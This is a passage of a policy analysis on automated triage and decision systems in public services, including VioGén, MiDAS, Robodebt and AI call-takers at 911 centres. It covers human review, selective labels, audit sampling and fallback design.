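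VioGén also illustrates Green's point about false reassurance. Eticas explains that a 2015 Spanish law requires supervision and auditing of automated government actions, but only where no human takes part. The rule therefore doesn't cover VioGén, because an officer reviews the rating, even though officers almost always accept it. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* adds that the group had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times since 2018, without result.

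The 95% figure predates the major overhaul that the government announced in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). In October 2026, the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of the system and its algorithms. A month later, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose technical incidents in both VioGén and its successor, VioGén 2 (Sánchez, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*, 2026). The ministry is now preparing a new risk protocol after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, but the next government will have to introduce it (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026).

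### Averages from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 controlled experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. Differences were measured in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

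In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One research team that Vaccaro and colleagues cite found both patterns with the same experimental design:

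| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are bad at it override the AI at the wrong times. This supports the argument for letting a system triage alone when it outperforms people, which becomes more relevant as models improve.

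Newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

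These averages are a reason not to give a weaker judge the last word, but they don't settle who should do triage. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an agency has to choose before it knows which will do better with its own callers. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The 2026 update found better results when they divided the work, but it could not show that the division was the cause. An average can also hide safety improvements if it gives a needless nurse call the same weight as a missed emergency.

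### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of algorithmic advice in child protection. The trial took place in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children's households to one of two groups. Teams could see a machine-learning score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care, but only for households in one of the groups.

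Children in the first group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was barely statistically significant. The teams did not investigate more overall. They also did not simply follow the score, and investigated high-scoring children no more often than before.

Instead, they seem to have chosen better among those children. When teams couldn't see the score, the children they decided not to investigate who would have scored 20 went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was about 0.1. The teams' notes suggest that the score prompted them to consider the new allegation in light of the family's history. Most of the benefit came in complex cases, where automation bias might have done the most damage.

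The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have broken the law. The algorithm did not use the current allegation, so a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the 30% of children with the highest scores had been investigated, and made assumptions in the algorithm's favour. The teams with the score still did better under realistic assumptions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

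The trial is therefore good evidence that staff do better with a score than without one, but weak evidence that they do better than software alone. Staff would find it harder to outperform a system that used the allegation as well as the records. After the trial, the county made the tool available for all children.

### Why some reviewers do better

The American reviewers' most obvious advantage was information that the software lacked. Allegheny's staff had heard the call and could see correct records when the tool's inputs were wrong. Colorado's teams knew the current allegation. In Spain, the officer types in the answers that the formula uses, so much of the officer's evidence is already in the software. But the officer also meets the woman and can notice fear that the form does not record, so a lack of extra information cannot fully explain the 95%.

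The time reviewers have may matter as much. About a quarter of the discussions in Colorado lasted 15 minutes or more. The phone line rates 88,300 callers non-urgent in a year, or about 242 a day. A nurse who checked them all in an eight-hour shift without breaks would have about two minutes for each, so in practice she would be checking summaries.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they notice. Social workers in Colorado kept full control over the decision, and staff in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval only to override the highest scores. Australia's home-care assessors have the necessary information and often plenty of time with the person, but they are not allowed to change the result. Having formal authority does not by itself make reviewers use it, as the example of the Spanish officers shows.

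Training helped in both Allegheny and Colorado. Allegheny's staff already knew how to judge a call without the score. Social workers in the Colorado trial practised beforehand on examples designed to stop them from relying on the score alone.

Feedback is the condition these studies cover least. A nurse who never learns which callers ended up in hospital cannot tell whether her overrides were right, and a run of uneventful days may persuade her that checking is pointless. In Allegheny, investigators could at least report what they found when staff sent them out, but there was no such report on families that staff decided not to investigate.

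No study here varied these conditions one at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to records, time and earlier experience likely reasons for what they saw, but cannot separate the effects of the three. An agency that copied only one of these conditions might not get the same result.

### Whether a weak check is worse than none

Even if reviewers catch few errors, removing them would make a service worse, because it would then catch none. Green explicitly rejects the idea that nothing would be lost, and does not want governments to depend on software that decides alone. Officers in Spain rarely use their power to raise a rating, but if Spain abolished it, the women whom they do move into a higher category would lose protection.

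On the phone line, a hurried nurse who catches only 20% of the 100 emergencies the software missed still gets help to 20 more people, as long as she can raise urgency ratings but not lower them.

A better objection to her job is that she could do more good elsewhere. At two minutes per caller, the checks take about 2,940 hours a year, or 147 hours for each emergency she finds. Even if she caught all 100 emergencies, she would spend 29 hours on each. Lowering the software's threshold from 50 to 40 takes 163 extra nurse calls for each additional emergency, or about 27 hours at ten minutes per call. These figures are an argument against having a person skim every result, but a much weaker one against having her call a smaller group, chosen by routing rules, that the software is likely to get wrong.

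Green's worry about false reassurance also matters here, because it can mean that adding a nurse leaves more callers without help. A manager who trusts the nurse to catch mistakes might accept cheaper software that misses 7% of the 2,000 urgent callers instead of 5%. The software would then miss 140 people. The nurse would catch 20% of them, or 28, and the other 112 would get no help. The better software would miss only 100, even with no nurse. If the nurse catches 20% of the misses, any software that misses more than 6.25% of urgent callers leaves more people without help than the better software does alone. The manager should therefore choose the software as if nobody were going to check it.

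To do this calculation, the manager has to know how many of the software's mistakes the nurse catches. The service can find out by taking old cases with known outcomes, giving them deliberately wrong scores, adding them to her queue, and counting how many she corrects. Test cases take time, and she may become more alert if she knows about them, so the service should spread them over months and make sure real callers don't wait longer. Under Green's proposal, an agency would need this kind of evidence before it could present her as a safeguard. An agency that wants to remove her should have to meet the same standard, because it is claiming that the software does at least as well without her.

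## How errors stay hidden when nothing else sorts the cases

A service can test its reviewers on old cases only if it knows how those cases turned out. Once software alone sorts the cases, the service stops learning what happened to the people it turns away. On the phone line, nurses ring the 11,700 callers whom the software flags as urgent and find that 1,900 are urgent and 9,800 are not. Nobody speaks to the other 88,300, of whom 100 are also urgent, so the service can count its false alarms but not the emergencies it missed.

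The records would look the same if the software were much worse. Suppose it missed 15% of urgent callers instead of 5%, and about 2,235 people had rung with emergencies instead of 2,000. Nurses would still find 1,900 emergencies and 9,800 false alarms, but 335 people would have gone without help instead of 100.

### Outcomes only for the people who get through

This is the problem of selective labels, a "label" being the recorded outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have returned for his hearing. The known outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges thought safe to release, and these are a poor sample of defendants in general.

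*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is widespread outside criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out. It also affects any attempt to replace a system. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging the new system come from the old one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. To test a model, researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten whom the model rates riskiest, and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. They can compare that count with the number who failed to return among the stricter judge's 80, without guessing anyone's outcome. The method works because some judges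 are more lenient than others. On the phone line, an office that used a threshold of 40 would resemble the lenient judge, and its records would include some of the emergencies that other offices miss at 50. Those records don't exist if every office uses 50.

Other methods estimate the missing outcomes from the recorded ones, but they need strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets these out. One is that among people with the same recorded details, those with known outcomes are typical of the rest. A human judge can violate this by reacting to something outside the file, such as a defendant's manner in court. Another is overlap, meaning that every kind of person has some chance of getting through. Software that sorts alone avoids the judge's problem because it reacts only to what is in the file. But a fixed threshold leaves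 no overlap, because a caller who scores 35 never reaches a nurse.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. These corrections can give more weight to the few people of a certain kind who got through, but they can't help if nobody of that kind did.

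### Outcomes in someone else's records

The man who mistook his heart attack for indigestion may call an ambulance that evening. The hospital will have a record of a heart attack, and the phone line will have a record of a text message about antacids. Unless someone matches the two records, neither organisation will know the software made a mistake. If he stays at home and survives with a damaged heart, there may be no record of the heart attack.

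Matching call records to hospital admissions helps find errors, but it requires a shared identifier and permission to use health data. An admission also doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since some callers are rated correctly and become ill later. Other services have fewer records to match. A family that gives up on a housing list and moves in with relatives may never appear in another public record.

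Inspections have a similar gap. If an algorithm ranks a food factory as low risk, inspectors seldom go there, so they have little chance of finding contamination. In an opinion article for Policy Options, Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart blame three listeria deaths in 2024 on the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's reliance on an algorithm and bad data to choose which plants to investigate.

Complaints do little to show how many people the software misses. If 10% of the phone line's 100 missed callers ask for a review and half of those reviews succeed, the service sees five mistakes in a year of 100,000 calls, which looks like an excellent record. It would also see five if the software had missed 335 people and only 3% of them had asked. The service cannot tell these situations apart unless it knows what share of wronged callers complain. Australia's home-care review figures have the same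 weakness, and the Ombudsman's investigation did not measure an error rate either.

### No second opinion to disagree with

When a nurse and the software rate the same callers separately, their disagreements show where one of them may be wrong. If the software gives a breathless man a low urgency score of 30 but the nurse wants to ring him within the hour, someone can check which rating is right.

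Two separate ratings also make it possible to estimate how many people both have missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in the next catch have tags. Suppose the software flags 1,900 real emergencies. A nurse then rates all the callers without seeing their scores and finds 1,200 emergencies, of which the software had flagged 1,140, or 95%. If the software flagged 95% of all emergencies, there were 2,000 in total and it missed 100. The nurse found 60 of those, so both missed the other 40.

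The estimate is too low when the nurse and the software miss the same emergencies for the same reason. If 30 emergencies look harmless to both because the transcript dropped a word, the calculation gives a total of 1,970, which leaves them out. But without the nurse's ratings, the service has no estimate.

Running the same model several times is a poor substitute for a person who also sorts the cases. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o, an older language model, to sort 1,200 questions to Britain's prime minister into 21 topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included worked examples. Each chose the same topic as the human coders about 70% of the time. The set-ups disagreed with one another on 24% of the questions, so comparing them would have exposed many doubtful answers. But on 191 questions, all eight chose the same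 topic and the human coders chose a different one. Comparing the set-ups would have revealed none of these errors, which make up about half of the main set-up's total. The human coders may have been wrong about some of the 191, and choosing a topic is a different task from judging urgency.

Agreement can also make a system look more accurate than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed.

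### Retraining on past decisions

So far the software has only failed to reveal its mistakes. If the service retrains it on its own records, the mistakes can grow.

Suppose 1,000 callers a year describe indigestion, and 40 of them are having a heart attack. The software flags some of the 1,000, including 20 of the 40, and nurses confirm those 20. The records list the other 20 as non-urgent, because nobody rang them and the phone line's staff never heard about their hospital admissions. A model trained on these records learns that 2% of indigestion callers are urgent, when the true figure is 4%. It gives these callers lower scores, so fewer of them reach a nurse the following year, and the next set of records contains even fewer confirmed heart attacks. After several rounds, indigestion may appear in the data as almost never urgent.

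Leaving out the callers with unknown outcomes avoids the false "non-urgent" entries but does not restore the missing information. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child-maltreatment hotline where outcomes are known only for the reports staff choose to investigate. Every method that learned from those outcomes did worse than with complete data. A model that only imitated the staff's decisions was unaffected, because the hotline had a record of every decision.

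De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest using agreement among experts to fill some of the gaps. If many experienced people consistently turn away a certain kind of case, a model could treat those cases as low risk. This assumption is dangerous if the experts share a prejudice, a possibility the 2018 paper also discusses. It is worthless when one piece of software makes all the decisions, because software with fixed rules always treats identical cases the same way, whether or not its decisions are right.

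A points table does not retrain itself, but officials can cause the same decline if they revise its weights using its own past results.

### The same fault in every office

Correlated errors, where one fault affects the same kind of person every time, are also harder to notice. Suppose twenty regional offices each handle 5,000 of the phone line's calls. If each office sorted callers by its own judgement and one was bad at recognising asthma, more of its callers would end up in hospital, and someone comparing the regions could ask why. If all twenty use software that underrates asthma, no region stands out, and the extra admissions look like the normal rate for the disease. Each office misses five people a year, too few for local staff to see a pattern even if all 100 people missed across the regions have asthma.

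Statistical methods that compare decision-makers have the same problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) estimates hidden outcomes by using differences between decision-makers who handle similar cases. A single national system has no such differences unless someone deliberately introduces them.

### What an audit would find

The obvious remedy is to check some of the 88,300 callers whom the software rated non-urgent. But only 100 of them are missed emergencies, so a small audit may find nothing. A random audit of 1,000 callers would find 1.1 missed emergencies on average, and the chance of finding none is

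(1 − 100/88,300)^1,000 ≈ 0.32, or 32%

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, auditors would need to check about 2,650 callers.

Even if 1,000 random checks turn up no missed emergencies, the total for the year could still be as high as about 260. Measuring the miss rate takes far more work than finding one case. An audit of 10,000 callers would find about 11 missed emergencies, and the year's total could still be anywhere from roughly 50 to 170.

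Auditors can find more missed emergencies by checking more callers from groups where misses are likely. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 added 9,860 callers, of whom 60 were urgent. The other 40 missed emergencies were among the 78,440 callers who scored below 40.

| Where the 1,000 audited callers come from | Missed emergencies found, on average | Chance of finding none |
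|---|---|---|
| Everyone rated non-urgent | 1.1 | 32% |
| Scores of 40 to 49 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Scores below 40 | 0.5 | 60% |

Auditing about 490 callers from the 40 to 49 band would give a 95% chance of finding one. But the man with the heart attack scored 35, so that audit would miss him. To find people like him, auditors need signs that don't depend on the score, such as a second call the same day or an emergency admission within the week. They should also choose some callers at random, which could reveal faults nobody has thought to look for.

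Auditors who oversample one band have to correct for it afterwards. If they check 600 callers from the 40 to 49 band and 400 from below it, each missed emergency they find in the band represents about 16 callers. Each one they find below it represents about 196, so a single chance find below 40 can change the estimate a great deal.

To avoid the common-cause failure described earlier, auditors should ring the callers and ask what happened instead of rereading the transcript.

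The service could also have nurses ring a random 1% of non-urgent callers on the day they call. These 883 calls a year, or two or three a day, would find about one missed emergency a year in time to help. The main benefit is that every kind of caller would have some chance of speaking to a nurse, which provides the overlap that a fixed threshold removes.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Two government systems, one that made fraud findings about unemployment benefits and one that raised debts against welfare recipients, show how long it can take to discover and correct automated mistakes. Neither system did triage. Their mistakes should be easier to discover than under-triage, because people who are falsely accused usually know it.

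In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a rule-based program, to identify fraud and impose penalties. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the program's conclusions. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes how some people lost their homes or went bankrupt because of the penalties.

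Early evidence of the scale of the errors came from contested cases. In August 2015 the agency disclosed that it was withdrawing 8,500 cases from a backlog of hearings so its own staff could review them. By September staff had checked 7,328 and upheld only 582 fraud findings, or 8%, FOX 17 (2015) reported. That August, after 22 months, the agency also stopped letting the program decide cases alone.

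Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress, called for a review of every case that the program had decided alone. The state then reviewed 22,427 such cases and found an error rate of 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The full review ended in August 2017 and covered cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed:

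| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The 85% therefore measures false findings of fraud and does not mean that 85% of these people owed nothing.

The results also show that appeals can miss most errors. People had resolved 4,955 cases by appealing, or about 7% of the total. The agency reversed about 44,100 of the 62,784 cases without an appeal, or 70%, so most people who did not appeal had received a wrong finding. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014. Some may therefore not have known about the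 finding in time to appeal.

The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that a human check helped, although the program may have sent investigators different kinds of cases. But at 44%, that rate is still very high. A partial count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) suggests one reason. In 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been working while claiming. Investigators who relied on the same averaged wages would have made the same mistake as the program.

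Correcting the findings took much longer than stopping the program. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. The same year, the state settled one lawsuit by agreeing to notify people of accusations and give them time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Another group had sued in 2015. The Michigan Attorney General announced an agreement with them seven years later in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). In January 2024, a judge approved the $20 million payment to about 3,000 people.

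### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, divided evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then had no income and claimed benefits from January to June. Her earnings average A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits.

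Before Robodebt, staff at the Department of Human Services investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed that step and left recipients to disprove the debt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the scheme was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

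The department treated a failure to respond as grounds for a debt, although only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online version had debts based on averaging.

Davy points out in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that Robodebt sent notices without anyone considering the individual case, whereas Australia's home-care assessors at least meet the person.

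Recipients and journalists exposed the problem within months of the full launch in September 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years because the official checks failed or had no effect. Tribunal members set aside some debts, ruling that averaging could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for the department to correct those individual cases and go on averaging everyone else's income.

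The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system complied with the law, and ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. An outside auditor can therefore make errors harder to discover if officials control what the auditor sees.

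Two court cases in 2019 led the government to seek advice from its chief legal adviser, who found that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. The scheme had carried out 220,000 reviews before early 2017 and about 929,000 between then and November 2019, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), so about four in five reviews came after the problem was public.

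In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, affecting about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had repaid a total of about A$751 million. No figure comparable to Michigan's 85% exists, because the government refunded or cancelled the averaged debts without working out what each person really owed.

A court approved a further A$475 million in robodebt compensation in June 2026. The first payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The money will go to about 125,000 people, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

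### Whether logs make software easier to audit

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that software is easier to audit than people. It can log every answer, score and rule, whereas a nurse may not remember why she told a caller to rest. Auditors can also rerun an old case with one detail changed, such as the caller's age, to see whether it affects the score.

The Michigan and Australian cases partly support this. Michigan could list the decisions it had to recheck, and Australia could identify whom to refund, because each system had repeated one calculation and left a record of it. If hundreds of officers had each misjudged people's incomes in different ways, nobody would have known which decisions to reopen.

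But a log is useful only if it contains the evidence behind each result. According to Carr, lawyers for people accused of fraud through MiDAS found that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the findings. A service that uses a language model also has to keep the original outputs, because rerunning a case may not reproduce them. When Yorke ran an unchanged set-up five times, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. Yorke could not recheck the outputs of the first experiment because they were lost when a cloud environment was deleted.

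Auditors must also be able to compare the log with what happened to people. A perfect record of 88,300 low scores does not show which 100 were wrong. To find those errors, the service needs hospital records or calls from nurses, and it has to pay for them even when nobody has complained.

Errors can also stay hidden when the software chooses which cases auditors check. Yorke applied one rule for sending uncertain answers to human review and found that it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. If auditors look only at cases the software marks as doubtful, they may check almost nothing and report almost no errors. They will also miss wrong answers that the software rates with high confidence.

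Finally, someone has to act on what an audit finds. Besides the audit body, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legally requiring departments to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and publishing important first-instance tribunal rulings on social security. When one person proves that a calculation is wrong, everyone else whose debt came from the same calculation can then use the published ruling as evidence.

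## What working fallbacks look like

A fallback is meant to bring in a person while the result can still change, whereas an audit finds mistakes after they have taken effect. A fallback works only if something triggers the handover, someone is free to take the case, and that person has information the software lacked or did not use. Some of the clearest examples come from American emergency call centres, which have begun to let software answer some calls.

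### One question about a known crash

A car crash in New Orleans typically brings 20 or more calls to 911, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. While staff answer them, someone calling about a heart attack waits in the same queue, because staff can't tell what a call is about until they answer it. Since autumn 2023, the city's 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), has used software from Carbyne to reduce the number of repeat calls in the queue.

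OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out the rules for the software, which answers only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It gives the location of the crash and asks whether the caller is ringing about it. If the caller says yes, it tells them that 911 already knows about the crash and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have more to report. Any other answer, in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person.

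Fox News reports that the software also sends callers back to staff when it cannot understand them. It is not a large language model, and it cannot end a call, send an ambulance or judge how urgent a call is. It has one permitted task, and staff handle everything else. If it mishears a local accent, the caller loses some time but still reaches a person.

OPCD, New Orleans' 911 agency, has not replaced its dispatchers with AI, and its director, Karl Fasold, says callers go to a human 90% of the time. But in August 2026 the Shreveport Times, a newspaper in northern Louisiana, ran the incorrect headline "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human". Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) names the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek among the outlets that published similar stories. The Shreveport Times' parent company agreed to change the headline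 on 10 August, and the paper had apologised by the next day, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

The software seems to save a useful amount of work. Fasold says it saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day in an agency about 40% short of full staffing, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* says the software can be expected to handle about six of every 20 calls about a crash, and that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average. Carbyne sells the product, and no independent study has confirmed its figures.

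The system is weakest when a caller says yes but means something else. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Government Technology reports that the software answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that the incident was recorded as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. It is unclear why the software answered those calls, since its rules require an earlier report of a crash nearby.

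Twenty seconds is a short delay, and both callers reached a human. But a witness who had seen a truck hit people could honestly have said yes to a question about an accident on that street, and then hung up. OPCD normally calls back people who hang up while waiting in the queue, but not those who say yes, because it no longer counts their calls as abandoned. A mistaken yes is therefore the error this design is least able to correct.

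### When the transfer leads back to the queue

The software answers only because no call-taker is free, so a caller who says no goes back to waiting for the same busy call-takers. The software does not judge urgency, so a man having a heart attack beside the crash gets no priority over drivers who stayed on the line to describe the damage.

He still benefits, but only because other people leave the queue. Suppose five call-takers spend two and a half minutes on each call, and he is behind 20 people ringing about the crash. Without the software, he waits about ten minutes. If six of the 20 say yes and hang up, he waits about seven. If all 20 say they have something to add, he still waits about ten.

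He could even wait longer if the question made him lose his place. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, draws this lesson from a call-back system for 101, the police non-emergency number. A caller can hang up and wait for a call while the system holds their place as if they were still on the line. Some forces instead put these callers in a separate queue or gave them lower priority. The College warns against both because they make the service worse.

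OPCD could go further and put callers who say no ahead of those the software hasn't asked yet. Callers who say no are more likely to be reporting something new, so this would probably get help to the heart attack patient sooner. But the software would then be deciding which emergency callers come first, which OPCD has so far avoided. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold promised not to use the tool for other kinds of 911 call until the agency can be sure it works.

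Adding call-takers, or keeping one free for transfers, would shorten the wait without giving the software more power. An agency that adopted the software because it couldn't fill its posts may be unable to do either. Having too few staff would be a much bigger problem in an outage, when every call comes back to them at once.

### A staffed line beside the automated one

In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months during a critical staffing shortage, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The Lake County 911 website lists a separate number for non-emergencies, so residents with an emergency can dial 911 instead.

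Other centres divide their calls in the same way. Brown County, Wisconsin, which received about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, began using an assistant called AVA in October 2026. AVA answers only calls that used to go to the non-emergency phone menu, according to WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Salt Lake County planned to start using an AI agent on its non-emergency line on 4 December 2026, with trained dispatchers still answering 911, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

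A staffed line protects people even when the software fails completely, and callers can dial it directly without having to persuade the software to let them through. But it relies on callers to choose the right number, and someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will choose the wrong one. A centre therefore also needs a way to recognise emergencies on its non-emergency line.

It is unclear how Lake County's software decides to transfer a caller, or how often it gets this wrong. The figure of 35,000 calls measures only its workload. If one caller in 1,000 had an emergency and the software failed to recognise a tenth of those emergencies, it would have missed three or four people without changing that figure.

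Figures from other centres have a similar gap. Local News 8 reports that "AI Annie", the assistant in Idaho Falls, handled 62% of non-emergency calls, passed the other 38% to staff and had a "success rate" of 94%. The remaining 6% could be needless transfers of lost-property calls or, far more seriously, fires that it failed to notice.

Salem, Oregon, wanted its AI assistant to handle at least 40% of calls and reached 60.7% in about a month, according to OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). If the assistant fails to recognise an emergency and handles the call itself, that call counts towards the target in the same way as one about a stray dog. A centre that wants its fallback to work should also set a target for how many emergencies reach a person, and make test calls to check whether it is meeting that target.

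### Asking for a person, or sounding in need of one

In Salem, a caller who says "dispatcher" three times gets a live person. Requiring the word three times presumably stops the software from transferring callers who only mention a dispatcher in passing. But it delays callers who need a live person, and someone who doesn't know the rule may give up after asking twice.

People will only ask for a human if they realise they're talking to a machine. In New Orleans, the voice is obviously artificial, but the agency doesn't tell callers that they are speaking to AI. As voices improve, a service that relies on callers to ask for a human will have to tell them this at the start of the call.

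Software can also transfer a call without being asked when it detects signs of danger. The assistant in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, does so when it recognises certain keywords, according to Gov1's *Wis. counties turn to AI to manage non-emergency police calls*. ClickOrlando (2025) describes a call to the non-emergency line in Volusia County, Florida, about a crash in which nobody seemed hurt. When a passenger mentioned chest pains, the software passed the call to a 911 dispatcher. A reporter who rang Waukesha County's line about chest pain was also transferred, and was told they could hang up and dial 911 instead, according to CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*.

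Both are encouraging, but "chest pain" is about the easiest phrase to put on a list. An emergency is much harder to recognise in "I've had a funny stomach since lunch". To find out whether the transfer works for such callers, a centre would have to test it on recordings of real emergencies in which the caller never used an alarming word.

The assistant in Idaho Falls listens for sounds that should trigger a transfer to a person. The one in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, uses voice analysis and words such as "fire" and "smoke" to detect emergencies, but shouting, music and other conversations can confuse it, according to Ozaukee Press' *After a few hiccups, Ava settling in at sheriff’s office*. People are more likely to shout when someone is in danger, so this fault could affect those who most need a transfer. In a doubtful case, a centre can treat noise as a reason to involve a person, and accept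 that dispatchers will sometimes answer noisy calls that are not emergencies.

Neither kind of trigger would do much for the tenant in the earlier example, who goes quiet because someone is standing behind him. He can't ask for an officer, and he says nothing alarming for the system to detect. A rule that transfers callers after long pauses might help him, but it would also transfer many people who pause for harmless reasons, such as looking for a pen.

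The next step is to pass on what the caller has already said. In Clark County, Washington, the software sends the details it gathers to the call-taker with the transferred call, so nobody has to start again, according to *Meet AVA* by CRESA, the county's emergency communications agency. This saves time, but it can also pass on a mistake, because a dispatcher who reads "no injuries" may not ask about injuries. She can reduce that risk by repeating one or two of the most important questions.

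### Confidence thresholds and the errors they miss

Software can also hand a case to a person when its confidence in an answer is low. *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls* describes an assistant in Akron, Ohio, that transfers callers it cannot help to a person. Many systems use a confidence threshold to decide when to hand over a case. The model produces an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below the threshold, a person takes the case. Otherwise the answer takes effect.

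The confidence number is different from the urgency score on the public health phone line. A caller can have a low urgency score and a high confidence number, which means the model rates the call as almost certainly not urgent.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 callers into urgent and non-urgent, and nurses later ring all of them to find out which ones it misclassified.

| Model's confidence | Callers | Wrong answers |
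|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.95 or more | 700 | 14 |

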